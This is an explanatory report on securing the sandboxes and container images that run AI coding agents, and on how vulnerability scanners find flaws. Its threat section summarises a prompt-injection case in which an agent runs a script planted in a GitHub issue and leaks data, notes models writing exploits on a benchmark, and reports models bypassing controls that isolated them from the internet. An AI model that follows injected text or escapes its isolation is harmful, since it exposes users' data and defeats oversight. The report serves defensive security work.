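# Securing the sandboxes and container images that run AI agents

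## What does an AI agent's sandbox consist of, and where can it be vulnerable?

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop, using tools such as a shell, a browser or a package installer. A coding agent, for example, reads a programmer's files, writes code, runs it, looks at the result and tries again. Most of that code runs before anyone has read it, so developers often confine the agent to a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent's code and commands can access only certain files and network addresses.

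Most sandboxes start from an image, a ready-made package of files that holds command-line tools, programming languages and many libraries. Some of that software has flaws, and so does the software that isolates the sandbox from the host machine. Securing a sandbox means finding and fixing known flaws and limiting the damage from undiscovered ones.

Many people run coding agents without a sandbox. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports an informal survey of 68 coding-agent users, of whom 26 currently used a sandbox and 35 never had. About a third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use may well be lower in the wider population.

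### The parts of a sandbox

Suppose a developer gives a coding agent a repository of Python code (a project's files and their history) and asks it to repair a function. The platform starts a sandbox with Python in it, where the agent installs a package the project needs, edits the function and runs the tests. OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Codex, describes nearly the same sequence. The platform prepares a container with the repository and the developer's setup scripts, then sets the level of internet access. The agent then runs terminal commands in a loop until it has an answer and a list of changed lines to present.

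An image is the packaged file system from which a container or sandbox starts. It consists of layers, each a set of added, changed or deleted files. Docker's *Understanding the image layers* gives an example of a Python application with five layers. From the bottom up, the first contains basic commands and a package manager such as apt, the second the Python runtime and pip, Python's package installer, the third a file listing the packages the application needs, the fourth those packages, and the fifth the application's source code. A finished layer never changes, so many images can share the lower layers. An image used to build other images is called a base image, and the images built on it inherit its files and its flaws. Developers usually request an image by its tag, a readable name that the publisher can move to a newer build, whereas a digest, which is a hash, identifies exactly one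 image.

A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files and the network but shares the kernel of the host, the machine on which the sandbox runs. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs must make system calls to it to open a file or send data. When a container starts, the layers of its image appear as a single file tree, with one extra directory for the changes that container makes. If the agent in the example runs `pip install`, the new package goes into that directory. The image doesn't change, so an inventory of the image will not include the package.

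After a setup script runs, Codex keeps the resulting container state for up to 12 hours and starts later tasks from it. Packages that were never in the image can therefore carry over from one task to the next and, on business accounts, from one user to another.

A container uses the host's kernel, not one from its image. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017), a bulletin from the US standards institute, says that an image should hold only the executables and libraries the application itself needs, and that the host's kernel supplies the rest. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products. Inside the one built on ordinary containers, the command that prints the kernel version returned the host's version.

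The isolation engine is the software that separates a sandbox from its host. Ordinary containers usually use runc, which sets up the container's restricted view of the system. The container's processes then make system calls directly to the host kernel. gVisor places a userspace kernel between the sandbox and the host kernel. This is a program that handles the sandbox's system calls itself. Firecracker runs microVMs, which are small virtual machines with their own kernel and few emulated devices.

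Two more parts of the job lie at least partly outside the sandbox. One is the source of the package, which for Python is usually the public index PyPI. The other is any credentials the job may need, such as a token for downloading a private package or a key for a test database. Codex handles both by splitting the task into phases. Setup scripts run first, with full internet access and access to the developer's secrets. The platform then removes the secrets and starts the agent, by default with no internet access. The developer can give the agent full access or limit it to a list of permitted domains, and all egress (network traffic that leaves the sandbox) goes through a proxy. However, ordinary environment variables stay in place for the whole task, so the agent can read any key stored in one.

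### Where the flaws can be

The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that someone can exploit, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the example, an attacker might read the database key, alter the code or stop the tests from running. The CVE Program is an international effort to catalogue such flaws. Each disclosed vulnerability has a public identifier (its CVE) and a record that describes it. Organisations with a defined area of responsibility, often the software's makers, assign the identifiers and publish the records. An identifier sometimes circulates in public before its record contains any details.

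An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Many vulnerabilities never have one. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix exists when someone first finds or exploits it. A scanner lists the software in an image and compares it with records of known vulnerabilities, so it misses flaws that nobody has recorded, which can include zero-days.

For the Python job, the first place to look for vulnerabilities is the software inside the container image, including the Python interpreter, the shell tools, and the libraries that unpack archives or parse image files. Suppose one of those libraries mishandles malformed archives, and the repository's test data includes an archive that an attacker made to exploit this flaw. When the tests open it, the attacker's code runs inside the sandbox.

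An escape occurs when code in a sandbox gains access to the host, usually through a flaw or misconfiguration in the isolation engine or the host kernel. Ordinary containers are the most exposed because they all share one kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents in microVMs, identifies this as the weakness of containers, since a kernel bug that affects one container affects every other container on the machine.

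Flaws can also be in the services that the sandbox can reach, such as the package index, the outbound proxy, the test database, or the system that issues credentials. An attacker who gets past the proxy can send the repository's code anywhere without touching the host. Prasakis calls the boundary between the sandbox and the host the south boundary, and the one between the sandbox and the network the north boundary. Either can fail while the other holds. The south boundary protects the host from the sandbox. The north boundary protects the data inside the sandbox from theft and protects other people's machines from the agent.

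An image scan examines only the software inside the image. The kernel and the isolation engine belong to the host, and whoever runs the host has to track and patch them separately. Even if the scanner finds nothing in the example's Python image, the host's kernel may still have a well-known vulnerability. The proxy and the package index usually run on other machines, so the scan does not cover them either. It also misses any package that the agent installs after the image is scanned. *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, R and Nath, 2026), a paper on cloud security, similarly treats vulnerable images, container breakouts and virtual machine escapes as separate threats.

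### How an agent differs from a server program

People developed container security mostly for server programs, which are fairly predictable. A web shop's container, for example, starts the same few processes every time. Chandramouli and colleagues write that operators intend containers to be "deployed but not changed", so an operator updates one by destroying it and starting another from a new image. A defender who finds a flawed tool in the image can therefore sometimes reasonably argue that the shop never runs it.

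An agent undermines both halves of that argument. It routinely changes its container by installing packages and writing files, and it chooses its commands at run time. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) explains that an agent's behaviour is not settled in advance by code that people can review, but depends on the model, the prompt and all the content that enters the model's context during the task. The right permissions can therefore change from one command to the next, as *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) points out. Installing a package requires network access and write access to the dependency folder, but the test run that follows should have neither. No single fixed set of rules can express that change, and the agent may issue dozens of such commands a minute.

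The agent can also run anything in the image, and the image tends to be large. Codex's default image is called universal. DigitalOcean's *Codex Universal* (2026) lists runtimes for Python, Node.js, Rust, Go, Ruby, PHP, Java, Swift and more. Our small Python job therefore runs in an image with compilers and interpreters for languages the project has never used. According to OpenAI's documentation, agents often perform better with a fuller set of tools, but this image is close to the opposite of the minimal one that the NIST bulletin recommends. Because the agent could run any of these programs, "nobody runs that program" is a much weaker reason for leaving a flaw unfixed.

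### Four sources of danger

Harm can begin with a mistake by the agent, instructions hidden in something it reads, a malicious package, or an agent that looks for flaws itself. Not all of these require a vulnerability in the CVE sense.

An agent can also do damage by mistake, without any attacker. The agent in the example might try to clear out old test results and delete the wrong directory. Wang and Zheng mention an unintended `rm -rf`, the Unix command that deletes a directory and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Podala Narasimha, writing about agents that manage servers, considers runaway loops the most likely harm in practice. In one of his scenarios, an agent keeps restarting a service when the actual fault is in a database the service depends on. His judgement is plausible, but his paper offers no measurements to support it. A sandbox protects against mistakes mainly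 by limiting what the agent can damage, and patching the image helps very little.

In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a case close to the running example. A developer asks the agent to fix a GitHub issue whose text contains a short script and a request to run it. The agent runs the script, which sends the project's last commit message to a stranger's server. A scanner would find nothing wrong, because every program worked as intended and the weakness lies in how the model treats text. A README file or the output of a test can carry similar instructions.

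A malicious package is one that someone has written or altered to do harm, whereas an ordinary vulnerable package has an accidental flaw. Merely installing a Python package can run its code with whatever permissions the installer has. A list of permitted domains offers little protection against this. OpenAI's preset list for common dependencies necessarily includes pypi.org, and harmful packages on PyPI come from the same address as harmless ones. The agent can also cause the problem itself. Prasakis cites malware that arrives when the model hallucinates a plausible package name that an attacker has registered.

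The risk from a malicious package also depends on when it is installed. During Codex's setup phase, the internet is fully open and the secrets are present, so a malicious package that a setup script installs can run its code while the secrets are there to steal. The same package can steal less if the agent installs it later, after the platform has removed the secrets.

The remaining case is a capable agent that searches its own surroundings for weaknesses. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, quotes results from ExploitGym, a May 2026 benchmark that measures whether models can turn reported vulnerabilities into working exploits. Its 898 tasks derive from real flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 and GPT-5.5 solved 120, while most other combinations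 of model and agent software solved fewer than 15. These figures are more than six months old and are best read as a lower bound. They cover only flaws that had already been reported, which defenders can look up and patch. OpenAI later reported that, in July 2026, models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

Several recent designs guard against agent misbehaviour whatever its cause. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) lists prompt injection, hallucination and adversarial behaviour as possible causes. It acknowledges that training and injection detectors reduce the risk but give no firm guarantee, so it treats the agent as potentially malicious and enforces the rules from outside the agent's reach. Prasakis goes further and assumes that the adversary has full privileges inside the sandbox. This assumption is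 for designing defences and doesn't imply anything about how often agents turn hostile. For the Python job, the developer should require the isolation engine, the kernel and the proxy to remain secure even if every command inside the sandbox is malicious.

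## How does a scanner decide that an image is vulnerable?

A scanner identifies the packages in an image and their versions, then looks them up in advisories that list known vulnerabilities. It doesn't run the software or search its code for mistakes. An error in the package records, the advisories or the comparison of version numbers can make the verdict wrong.

### From layers to an inventory

The scanner first unpacks the image's layers and applies them in order to produce the file tree a container would start with. *SBOMproof* (Bufalino, Blaise and colleagues, 2025) compared eight scanning tools and cloud services and found that most read only this final tree. Microsoft's tool reads every layer separately, so its inventory can include packages that a later layer has removed.

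The scanner then looks for the files in which package managers record what they have installed. On Debian Linux, dpkg keeps its list in `/var/lib/dpkg/status`, and on Alpine Linux, apk uses `/lib/apk/db/installed`. For Python or JavaScript packages, the scanner reads the metadata that pip or npm leaves beside the installed files. It can also read lock files, which give the exact version of each of a project's dependencies. Reading these records is far quicker than examining every program in the image.

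A Debian entry gives the package's name, version and architecture, and where necessary the source package it came from. Debian often builds several installable packages, called binary packages, from one source package. Debian's tracking page for *zlib*, a widely used compression library, lists twelve. They include `zlib1g`, the library itself, and `zlib1g-dev`, which programmers need to compile software against it. Debian's advisories name only the source package, `zlib`, so a scanner that searched them for `zlib1g` would find nothing.

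The result is an inventory. In a standard machine-readable format, such as SPDX or CycloneDX, it is an SBOM (software bill of materials). Each package in an SBOM normally has a package URL, or pURL, a single line that combines its type, distribution, name and version. For the zlib library in Debian 13, whose code name is trixie, it would be:

`pkg:deb/debian/zlib1g@1:1.3.dfsg%2Breally1.3.1-1?arch=amd64&distro=trixie`

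With a saved SBOM, a defender can check an image against new advisories without unpacking it again. However, an SBOM from one tool may not work in another. None of the tools that Bufalino and colleagues tested followed the pURL specification fully, and some scanners ignored the pURL. Trivy, for example, took the source package's name and version from an optional text field. It also needed an extra entry identifying the operating system and found no vulnerabilities without one. A vulnerable image can therefore get a clean report because different companies' tools wrote and read its SBOM, a problem the researchers call SBOM confusion. Their converter, sbomvert, recovers many of the lost findings but can't restore details that the original SBOM left out. Using tools from the same maker to create and scan an SBOM is safer.

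### One flaw in zlib, step by step

CVE-2026-27171 is a flaw in zlib that became public on 18 February 2026. Two zlib functions that combine checksums can enter a loop with no end condition and use up processor time. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-27171* (2026), the security firm 7ASecurity found the flaw during an audit. Suppose the Python job from the previous section uses an image based on Debian 13, and the developer scans that image in early March 2026.

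The inventory contains `zlib1g`, from the source package `zlib`, at version `1:1.3.dfsg+really1.3.1-1`. The 1 before the colon is the epoch, a counter that takes priority over everything after it when versions are compared. The 1 after the last hyphen is Debian's own revision number. The middle part contains the upstream version, which is the zlib project's own release number, 1.3.1. Debian's previous package was `1.3.dfsg`, where "dfsg" indicates that Debian had removed some files from the source. dpkg sorts `1.3.dfsg` after `1.3.1`, so the maintainer had to keep the old version and add "+really1.3.1" to make the new package count as newer.

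Next, the scanner looks up `zlib` for Debian 13. The matching record, *DEBIAN-CVE-2026-27171* (2026), is a copy of Debian's own in OSV, Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities. In February, the record's affected range began at 0, which covers every earlier version, and had no fixed version. The record also listed the installed version explicitly. The scanner therefore reports the package as vulnerable, with no fix available. It includes the package's version, the CVE and the severity from the record, 5.5 out of 10 or "medium". Debian's security team had classed the flaw as a minor issue that didn't need its own advisory, according to *CVE-2026-27171*, a page of Debian's security tracker.

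Debian 13 received a new package, `1:1.3.dfsg+really1.3.1-1+deb13u1`, on 7 November. Fluid Attacks' *Asymmetric denial of service* lists it as the fix for this CVE. The scanner can now compare the installed version with the fixed one. The epochs and upstream versions match, but the installed revision, `1`, sorts before `1+deb13u1`, so the scanner still marks the image as vulnerable, and its report can now name the upgrade. Once the developer rebuilds the image with the new package, the versions match and the finding disappears.

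The severity label in a scan report depends partly on whose score the scanner copies. Severity is usually scored with CVSS, on a scale from 0 to 10. *Security update for zlib* (2026), a notice from SUSE, another Linux distributor, lists four CVSS scores for this flaw. SUSE's own scores are 5.3 and 6.9, under two versions of CVSS, and the other two are 2.9 and 5.5, from the US National Vulnerability Database. SUSE assumed that an attacker could reach the flaw over a network, whereas the other two scores are for an attacker with local access. The 2.9 is for a difficult attack with a small effect, and the 5.5 is for an easy one with a large effect.

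### Why a plain version comparison goes wrong

The general record for this CVE uses upstream version numbers. OSV's *CVE-2026-27171* (2026), which comes from the CVE entry, lists versions from 1.2.12 up to but not including 1.3.2 as affected. Debian 13's repaired package is still version 1.3.1, so a scanner using this range would flag it as vulnerable.

The mismatch arises because distributions backport fixes. They apply the few changed lines to the older version in their stable release, since a new version might break programs that depend on the old one. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-27171* (2026) lists repaired zlib packages that are still version 1.3 in release 24.04 and 1.3.1 in release 26.04.

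Using the full Debian version doesn't help if the scanner compares it with the upstream number. Debian's zlib has an epoch of 1, while "1.3.2" has an implied epoch of 0, so every Debian version counts as newer than 1.3.2. The scanner would pass the flawed package too.

| Comparison | Package before the fix | Package after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream number 1.3.1 against 1.3.2 | Vulnerable (correct) | Vulnerable (wrong) |
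| Full Debian version against 1.3.2, in dpkg's order | Fixed (wrong) | Fixed (correct by luck) |
| Full Debian version against Debian's fixed version | Vulnerable (correct) | Fixed (correct) |

To check a distribution's packages, a scanner needs that distribution's advisories and its rules for sorting versions. But Bufalino and colleagues found that scanners consistently missed vulnerabilities in Debian packages whose versions mix digits and letters, which suggests that the scanners sort such versions incorrectly.

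The start of an affected range can be just as uncertain as the end. Ubuntu's security team traced the vulnerable code to zlib 1.3.0 and lists its older releases as unaffected. But the general record's range starts at 1.2.12, and Debian's tracker lists even its 1.2.11 package as vulnerable. OSV's range for Debian starts at 0, which can mean that nobody has established which version introduced the flaw. A scanner cannot settle such a disagreement, so it repeats the record it uses.

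The same problem is more serious for a second zlib flaw, CVE-2026-85091, a buffer overflow in which the program writes past the end of a block of memory. Debian's *CVE-2026-85091* lists versions 1.2.11 through 1.3.2 as affected. The upstream project fixed the flaw in zlib 1.4, but Debian 13 got the fix in the same November package, which is still version 1.3.1. Docker's *CVE-2026-85091* reproduces a narrower range, 1.3.1.2 through 1.3.2, which excludes plain 1.3.1. A scanner using that range would have passed Debian 13's package before the fix.

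Sometimes the image doesn't contain the flawed code. CVE-2026-22184 is in an extra program that comes with the zlib source, but Debian removed that program from its source package years ago, as Debian's *CVE-2026-22184* records. A scanner can't tell this from the upstream version number alone. Some scanners make a similar error with the kernel header files that many images include because some programs need them for compiling. These scanners list flaws in the Linux kernel, even though the container runs on the host's kernel.

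### Where the advisories come from

Distributions' trackers are the best guide to their own packages because they record backports and removed files for each release, but they have gaps. For Alpine, Bufalino and colleagues found that scanners often rely on a database that lists a package only after someone has confirmed that a CVE affects it, so packages that nobody has checked appear safe.

OSV brings records from many sources into one format. It holds both the Debian and the upstream record for the zlib flaw, and a scanner has to use the one that matches the package. OSV records for packages from an ecosystem such as Debian use that ecosystem's version numbers. Records for upstream projects can also identify the exact code changes that introduced and fixed a flaw.

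The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the US standards institute NIST, covers CVEs for all kinds of software. Its analysts add severity scores and machine-readable ranges of affected product versions to the records, a process called enrichment. Scanners depend on those ranges most for software that no distribution tracker covers, such as a program downloaded directly from its maker.

In 2026, many NVD records lack this added data. CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026). On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. It still publishes all CVEs in the NVD but labels those outside its priorities "Not Scheduled", MeriTalk reports. *NIST Just Changed How It Tracks and Prioritizes CVEs* (Jha, 2026) lists three priorities: flaws that the US cybersecurity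 agency CISA knows attackers have exploited, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order classes as critical.

NIST also dropped enrichment for the backlog from before March 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* quotes Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, as saying "our ability to keep up is just not there". The zlib flaw already had a full entry, with a score and a range of affected product versions. A flaw in a less prominent library might now have only a text description, which a scanner can't reliably match to a package. An unenriched record can still be useful, because the organisation that reports a CVE can supply the affected versions itself, and OSV uses them where they exist.

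### Four common scanners

Trivy builds the inventory and matches it against vulnerability databases in one program. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz, 2026) lists those databases as the NVD and OSS Index. Trivy almost certainly also uses data from Linux distributions, because it found nearly all the CVEs in Debian's tracker in tests by Bufalino and colleagues.

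The company Anchore divides the work between two tools. Syft reads the image and writes an SBOM, and Grype compares an SBOM or an image with Anchore's vulnerability database. Syft adds the source package and the distribution to each pURL, and Grype uses both to find the right advisory.

OSV-Scanner uses the OSV database. It can read a project's lock files as well as images, which suits coding agents because many of the packages they use come from the repository rather than the base image.

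Docker Scout also produces its own inventory. Its entry for CVE-2026-85091 lists advisories from NIST, Debian and Ubuntu, with a score of 8.3 from NIST and none from Debian. Bufalino and colleagues found that the version they tested treated Debian packages as safe if they were vulnerable but needed no immediate update. Debian's note on CVE-2026-27171 put it in much the same category, so a scanner that did this could have left it out for months.

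These tools also count flaws differently. Trivy and Grype report a flaw once for every binary package built from the affected source package, while Docker Scout reports it only once per source package. If an image contains both `zlib1g` and `zlib1g-dev`, Trivy lists the zlib flaw twice and Docker Scout lists it once, so a longer report doesn't necessarily mean a more vulnerable image. Scanners also usually work from local copies of their databases, and an out-of-date copy will miss recent CVEs.

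### Secrets and unsafe settings

A password left in an image has no CVE, so a scanner needs a separate check to find it. Secret scanners search files for text that looks like a key, token or password. TruffleHog, which Kapelinski and colleagues used, has more than 700 detectors. It can also test whether a credential still works, which matters because much harmless text looks like a key.

Baviskar and colleagues cite a study of more than 337,000 public and 8,000 private images, 8.5% of which contained exposed credentials. A secret scan should cover every layer, because anyone who downloads the image can extract a key from an earlier layer even if the developer deleted it in a later one. An agent in the sandbox may also be able to read any key that remains in the final file tree.

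Configuration checks compare an image with a list of recommended settings. They typically check whether the image runs its programs as root, the administrator account, when an ordinary user account would be enough. Dockle uses the Docker benchmark from the Center for Internet Security. Trivy has built-in checks for secrets and settings. None of these tools can determine from the image alone how a platform will start the sandbox, for example which host directories the sandbox will share.

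### What the method misses

Because the scanner starts from package records, it can miss software that has none. Suppose the build script for the Python image downloads a prebuilt program and copies it into `/usr/local/bin`. dpkg has no entry for the program, so an inventory based on dpkg's list omits it. Bufalino and colleagues cite research in which scanners failed to identify up to 70% of manually installed packages. One remedy is to search the build script for files added outside the package managers. DAVS, a tool described by Baviskar and colleagues, does this and detected 68% of the vulnerabilities in its test images. Agents' images are likely to have this problem because developers often install compilers and language runtimes with the makers' own scripts.

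Package records can also omit code that a program contains. Developers sometimes copy a library's code into their own project, which is known as vendoring, or link it statically, so that it becomes part of the finished program. Ubuntu's security team notes that klibc contains zlib 1.2.3 and that zsync contains zlib 1.2.1.1. Both copies are too old to have the checksum flaw, but a scanner that reads only package names would miss them. Some compiled programs, including most written in Go, contain a list of their components that a scanner can read, but many others do not.

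A vendored copy becomes visible to a scanner if someone files a separate CVE for it. The Perl module Compress::Raw::Zlib contained a vulnerable copy of zlib and received its own identifier, CVE-2026-3381. OSV's *DEBIAN-CVE-2026-3381* (2026) rates it 9.8, or critical, while OSV's Debian record for the zlib flaw gives 5.5. Debian's *CVE-2026-3381* lists Debian's builds of the module as fixed, even at older version numbers, because they use the system's zlib instead of the bundled copy. A developer who installs an old version from Perl's package index may well get the bundled zlib.

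The advisories also have gaps, because developers often fix a flaw without describing it as a security problem. The change log for zlib 1.3.2, reproduced in DragonFly BSD's *zlib-1.3.1-to-1.3.2.patch*, lists the checksum fix only as a check for negative lengths, alongside portability and build script changes. Someone requested a CVE for the flaw, which let scanners find older copies. Without the CVE, version 1.3.1 would have looked as safe as 1.3.2.

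Finally, a scanner that looks up known vulnerabilities will miss a flaw that nobody has reported. Version 1.3.2 of zlib was the recommended upgrade for CVE-2026-27171, but it contained the buffer overflow that later became CVE-2026-85091. Until that record existed, a fully updated copy of zlib could pass every scan. The next upstream release, 1.4, fixed 14 vulnerabilities in November 2026, according to the Russian news site OpenNET (*В библиотеке zlib 1.4 устранено 14 уязвимостей*, 2026).

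## How complete and consistent are scan results?

Scanners often produce very different lists of vulnerabilities for the same image. The largest comparison so far is ChimangoScan (Kapelinski et al., August 2026), which covers images on Docker Hub, the biggest public source of container images. Nearly every image had known vulnerabilities, but the scanners rarely agreed on which ones.

### A scan of 52,895 images

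The researchers found 12.7 million public repositories on Docker Hub, too many to scan. They ranked the images by "exposure", which is an image's downloads plus those of images built on it. Where base images build on one another, they counted each download for only one of them. They scanned the top 52,895 images, using the version tagged "latest" from each repository. These images account for 84.7% of all recorded downloads.

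Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner looked for vulnerabilities, Syft made an inventory, Dockle checked settings and TruffleHog searched for secrets. Running all six took a median of about two minutes per image.

At least one scanner found a known vulnerability in 96.3% of the images, and a critical one in 93.4%. The median image had 885 vulnerability findings, but that total counts a flaw once for each scanner that reports it. Counting each CVE only once reduced the median from 947 to 260 in *A Uniform Random-Sample Security Measurement of Docker Hub Images*, a follow-up by Kapelinski and Kreutz that scanned 2,879 randomly chosen images. Of those images, 94.4% had a critical vulnerability, so heavily used images are about as safe as ordinary ones.

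Much of the problem comes from base images. People have downloaded the Alpine base image 11.8 billion times and images built on it roughly 71 billion times. Scans found CVE-2026-27171, the zlib flaw from the previous section, in 23,726 images. Kapelinski and colleagues used a map of which images share layers to count another 1,129,391 images built on a layer with that flaw, about 49 for each affected image on the map. The real number could be higher because the map covers only 44% of the repositories, but some of the counted images may have installed a repaired zlib in a later layer.

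Images not updated within the past year had a median of 1,085 findings, compared with 414 for those updated more recently. An old image can gain findings without changing, because researchers keep discovering flaws in the software it contains.

The secret scan was much less informative. TruffleHog reported at least one secret in 76.9% of images. The researchers checked 1,100 of its 4.9 million alerts by hand and found three plausible credentials, so 99.7% were false alarms. About 60% were package checksums and operating system metadata, and many others were test files or examples from documentation. The random sample gave almost the same result, with five plausible credentials in 1,100 alerts. Still, a rate of three in 1,100 would mean roughly 13,000 plausible credentials across the whole study, so filtering and verifying these alerts makes more sense than ignoring them.

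### Do the scanners really agree on only 2.7%?

To compare the three vulnerability scanners, Kapelinski and colleagues treated two findings as the same if they had the same image, vulnerability identifier and package name. This left 80.7 million distinct findings, of which 66.8% appeared in only one scanner's results, 30.5% in two scanners' results and 2.7% in all three. The scanner with the most findings reported 66.9% of the total.

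The 2.7% figure depends heavily on OSV-Scanner. Trivy and Grype had 22.2 million findings in common. OSV-Scanner reported 38 million findings in total, but the published percentages imply that it shared at most about 7 million with either of them.

Naming differences probably explain some of that gap, since some tools list installed packages and others list source packages. OSV's Debian records also have their own identifiers, such as DEBIAN-CVE-2026-27171. If one scanner reports `zlib1g` with the CVE and another reports `zlib` with the Debian identifier, a strict comparison counts one flaw as two findings. Kapelinski and colleagues describe converting the scanners' severity labels to a common scale, but they don't describe matching alternative names.

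The random-sample study provides a partial test, because it compared findings by image and CVE, ignoring the package name. All three scanners then agreed on 11.1% of findings, about four times as many as before. But the share that came from a single scanner also rose slightly, to 70.5%. This can happen because ignoring package names merges shared findings too. If Trivy and Grype both report a flaw in five packages built from the same source, that counts as five shared findings under the first method and one under the second.

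Trivy's failures also reduced the agreement between scanners. It failed on about a fifth of the images in the main study, so no finding in those images could come from all three scanners. Four in five of its error messages reported a timeout while waiting for access to its local cache. The researchers were running many scans in parallel, and another process had locked the cache.

A rough calculation suggests that failed scans explain only part of the disagreement. Suppose the failed images contained a fifth of all findings, each reported by only one scanner. Without these images, 58% of findings would still be reported by only one scanner, and the share reported by all three would rise only from 2.7% to 3.4%. In the random sample, where Trivy failed on 33.7% of images, the same calculation gives 56% reported by only one scanner and 17% by all three. So the 2.7% figure greatly understates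 agreement, but the failures and package names can't account for most of the disagreement.

### Measuring the overlap between two scanners

The usual measure of overlap between two lists is the Jaccard index. It is the number of items on both lists divided by the number of items on at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose scanner A finds four vulnerabilities in an image, scanner B finds five, and three appear on both lists. The two lists contain six different vulnerabilities, so the index is 3/6, or 0.5. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

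The index is very sensitive to the names scanners use for flaws. If A lists one of the three shared flaws by its CVE and B lists it by GitHub's own identifier, a simple comparison counts two shared items out of seven. The index drops to 0.29, even though each scanner found the same flaws as before.

*Vexed by VEX Tools* (Churakova, Ekstedt and Schmid, 2025) used the index to compare seven tools on 48 Docker Hub images. The tools can write their results as VEX, a machine-readable format for stating whether a vulnerability affects a given product. Two findings matched if they had the same vulnerability identifier and the same component identifier.

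Trivy and Grype were the most similar pair, with an index of 0.694. Trivy scored 0.379 with Snyk and 0.329 with Docker Scout. Most other pairs scored far lower, and no vulnerability appeared on all seven lists. The sample included eight images that Docker Hub listed as free of vulnerabilities, and every tool found vulnerabilities in them.

Some of the lowest scores are poor measures of accuracy because the index is sensitive to differences in list length, though Churakova and colleagues wrongly describe it as robust to them. DepScan reported 18,680 vulnerabilities and Vexy 191, so the pair could not have scored above 0.01 even if DepScan had found everything on Vexy's list.

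When the researchers kept only findings with CVE identifiers, the score for Trivy and Grype rose to 0.76, while most other pairs barely changed. This suggests that differences in identifiers cause only a modest part of the disagreement. However, the test removes findings with other identifiers instead of translating those identifiers into CVEs. If one tool lists a flaw under its CVE and another lists it under GitHub's identifier, only the first finding remains, and it still counts as a mismatch. This affects OSV-Scanner most, because only 52% of its findings had CVE identifiers.

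The best score in the random-sample study was only 0.43. Trivy's failures may explain much of the difference. If the best pair was again Trivy and Grype, and their lists were about equally long, leaving out the failed images would raise the score to around 0.6.

### Other causes of disagreement

Churakova and colleagues found that tools with more databases in common gave more similar results, with a correlation of 0.88. They compared only database names, for only seven tools, but the link is plausible.

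Scanners that draw on the same databases can still report different results. In *Static Analysis Tool Discrepancies and the Pursuit of a Unified Vulnerability Database*, Boles (2025) ran Trivy and Grype on 927 official Docker images, using saved copies of their databases so that updates couldn't affect the comparison. Trivy used all nine of Grype's sources and nine others, but it reported 473,661 vulnerabilities, compared with Grype's 603,259. Only 675 of Grype's findings were duplicates under a second identifier. Boles attributes much of the difference to how each tool merges records from its sources. The tools also gave the same vulnerability different severities 60,799 times, which affects how people rank findings.

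How a scanner treats a single package can greatly change its results. *An Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Container Images for Scientific Data Analysis* (Kaur, Dugré and colleagues, 2020) compared scanners on images for brain research. Anchore alone reported 4,453 vulnerabilities, of which 4,443 were in `linux-libc-dev`, a package of kernel header files. Another scanner ignored that package, and a third reported only some of its flaws.

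Ordinary bugs in scanners also make results incomplete. Kaur and colleagues found that Anchore's scanner missed vulnerabilities in packages whose version had an epoch, as Debian's zlib does. In *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners*, Rosso, Jaffar and Brighente (2025) later found that Grype rejected some valid product identifiers and wrongly hid some results. Grype's developers fixed the second bug in version 0.88.0.

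The role of SBOMs is less clear. Churakova and colleagues ruled out SBOM quality as the main explanation because several tools still produced very different results from the same SBOM. But when Trivy and Grype both read an SBOM made by Trivy, their score was 0.10, compared with 0.694 when they scanned the images directly. That fits the SBOM confusion that Bufalino and colleagues found.

### Which findings are correct?

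The best scanner in ChimangoScan reported 66.9% of all the vulnerabilities that the three scanners reported between them, including any false alarms. This figure measures how much the scanners agree, not how accurate they are. A scanner that reported only real vulnerabilities would look incomplete if the other two reported many false ones, and a vulnerability that all three missed doesn't count against any of them.

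False alarms can be very common. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) combined the results of Trivy and Grype for four source code repositories and inspected the code by hand. Only 9 of the 113 reported vulnerabilities were real. This 92% false alarm rate doesn't carry over directly to images, because the sample is small and source code differs from a finished image.

Measuring accuracy properly requires an independent list of the vulnerabilities present, and every available list has weaknesses. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) builds its list from OSV, matching each vulnerability to exact versions of Python, JavaScript, Java and .NET packages. Any mistake in OSV is therefore repeated in the list, which probably favours tools that use OSV.

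Bufalino and colleagues used the security trackers of Debian and Alpine instead. They tested tools from six companies on popular images, counting each CVE once and leaving out kernel packages. They also left out CVEs from 2025 so that a slow database update wouldn't count as a missed detection. The Debian images had 261 vulnerabilities and the Alpine images had 78.

| Tools | Debian: found | Debian: missed | Debian: false alarms | Alpine: found | Alpine: missed | Alpine: false alarms |
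|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivy | 261 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 67 | 0 |
| Anchore (Syft and Grype) | 261 | 0 | 2 | 19 | 59 | 32 |
| Google | 261 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 71 | 0 |
| Docker Scout | 198 | 63 | 9 | 9 | 69 | 0 |
| Amazon | 63 | 198 | 1 | 11 | 67 | 0 |
| Microsoft | 11 | 250 | 0 | 11 | 67 | 0 |

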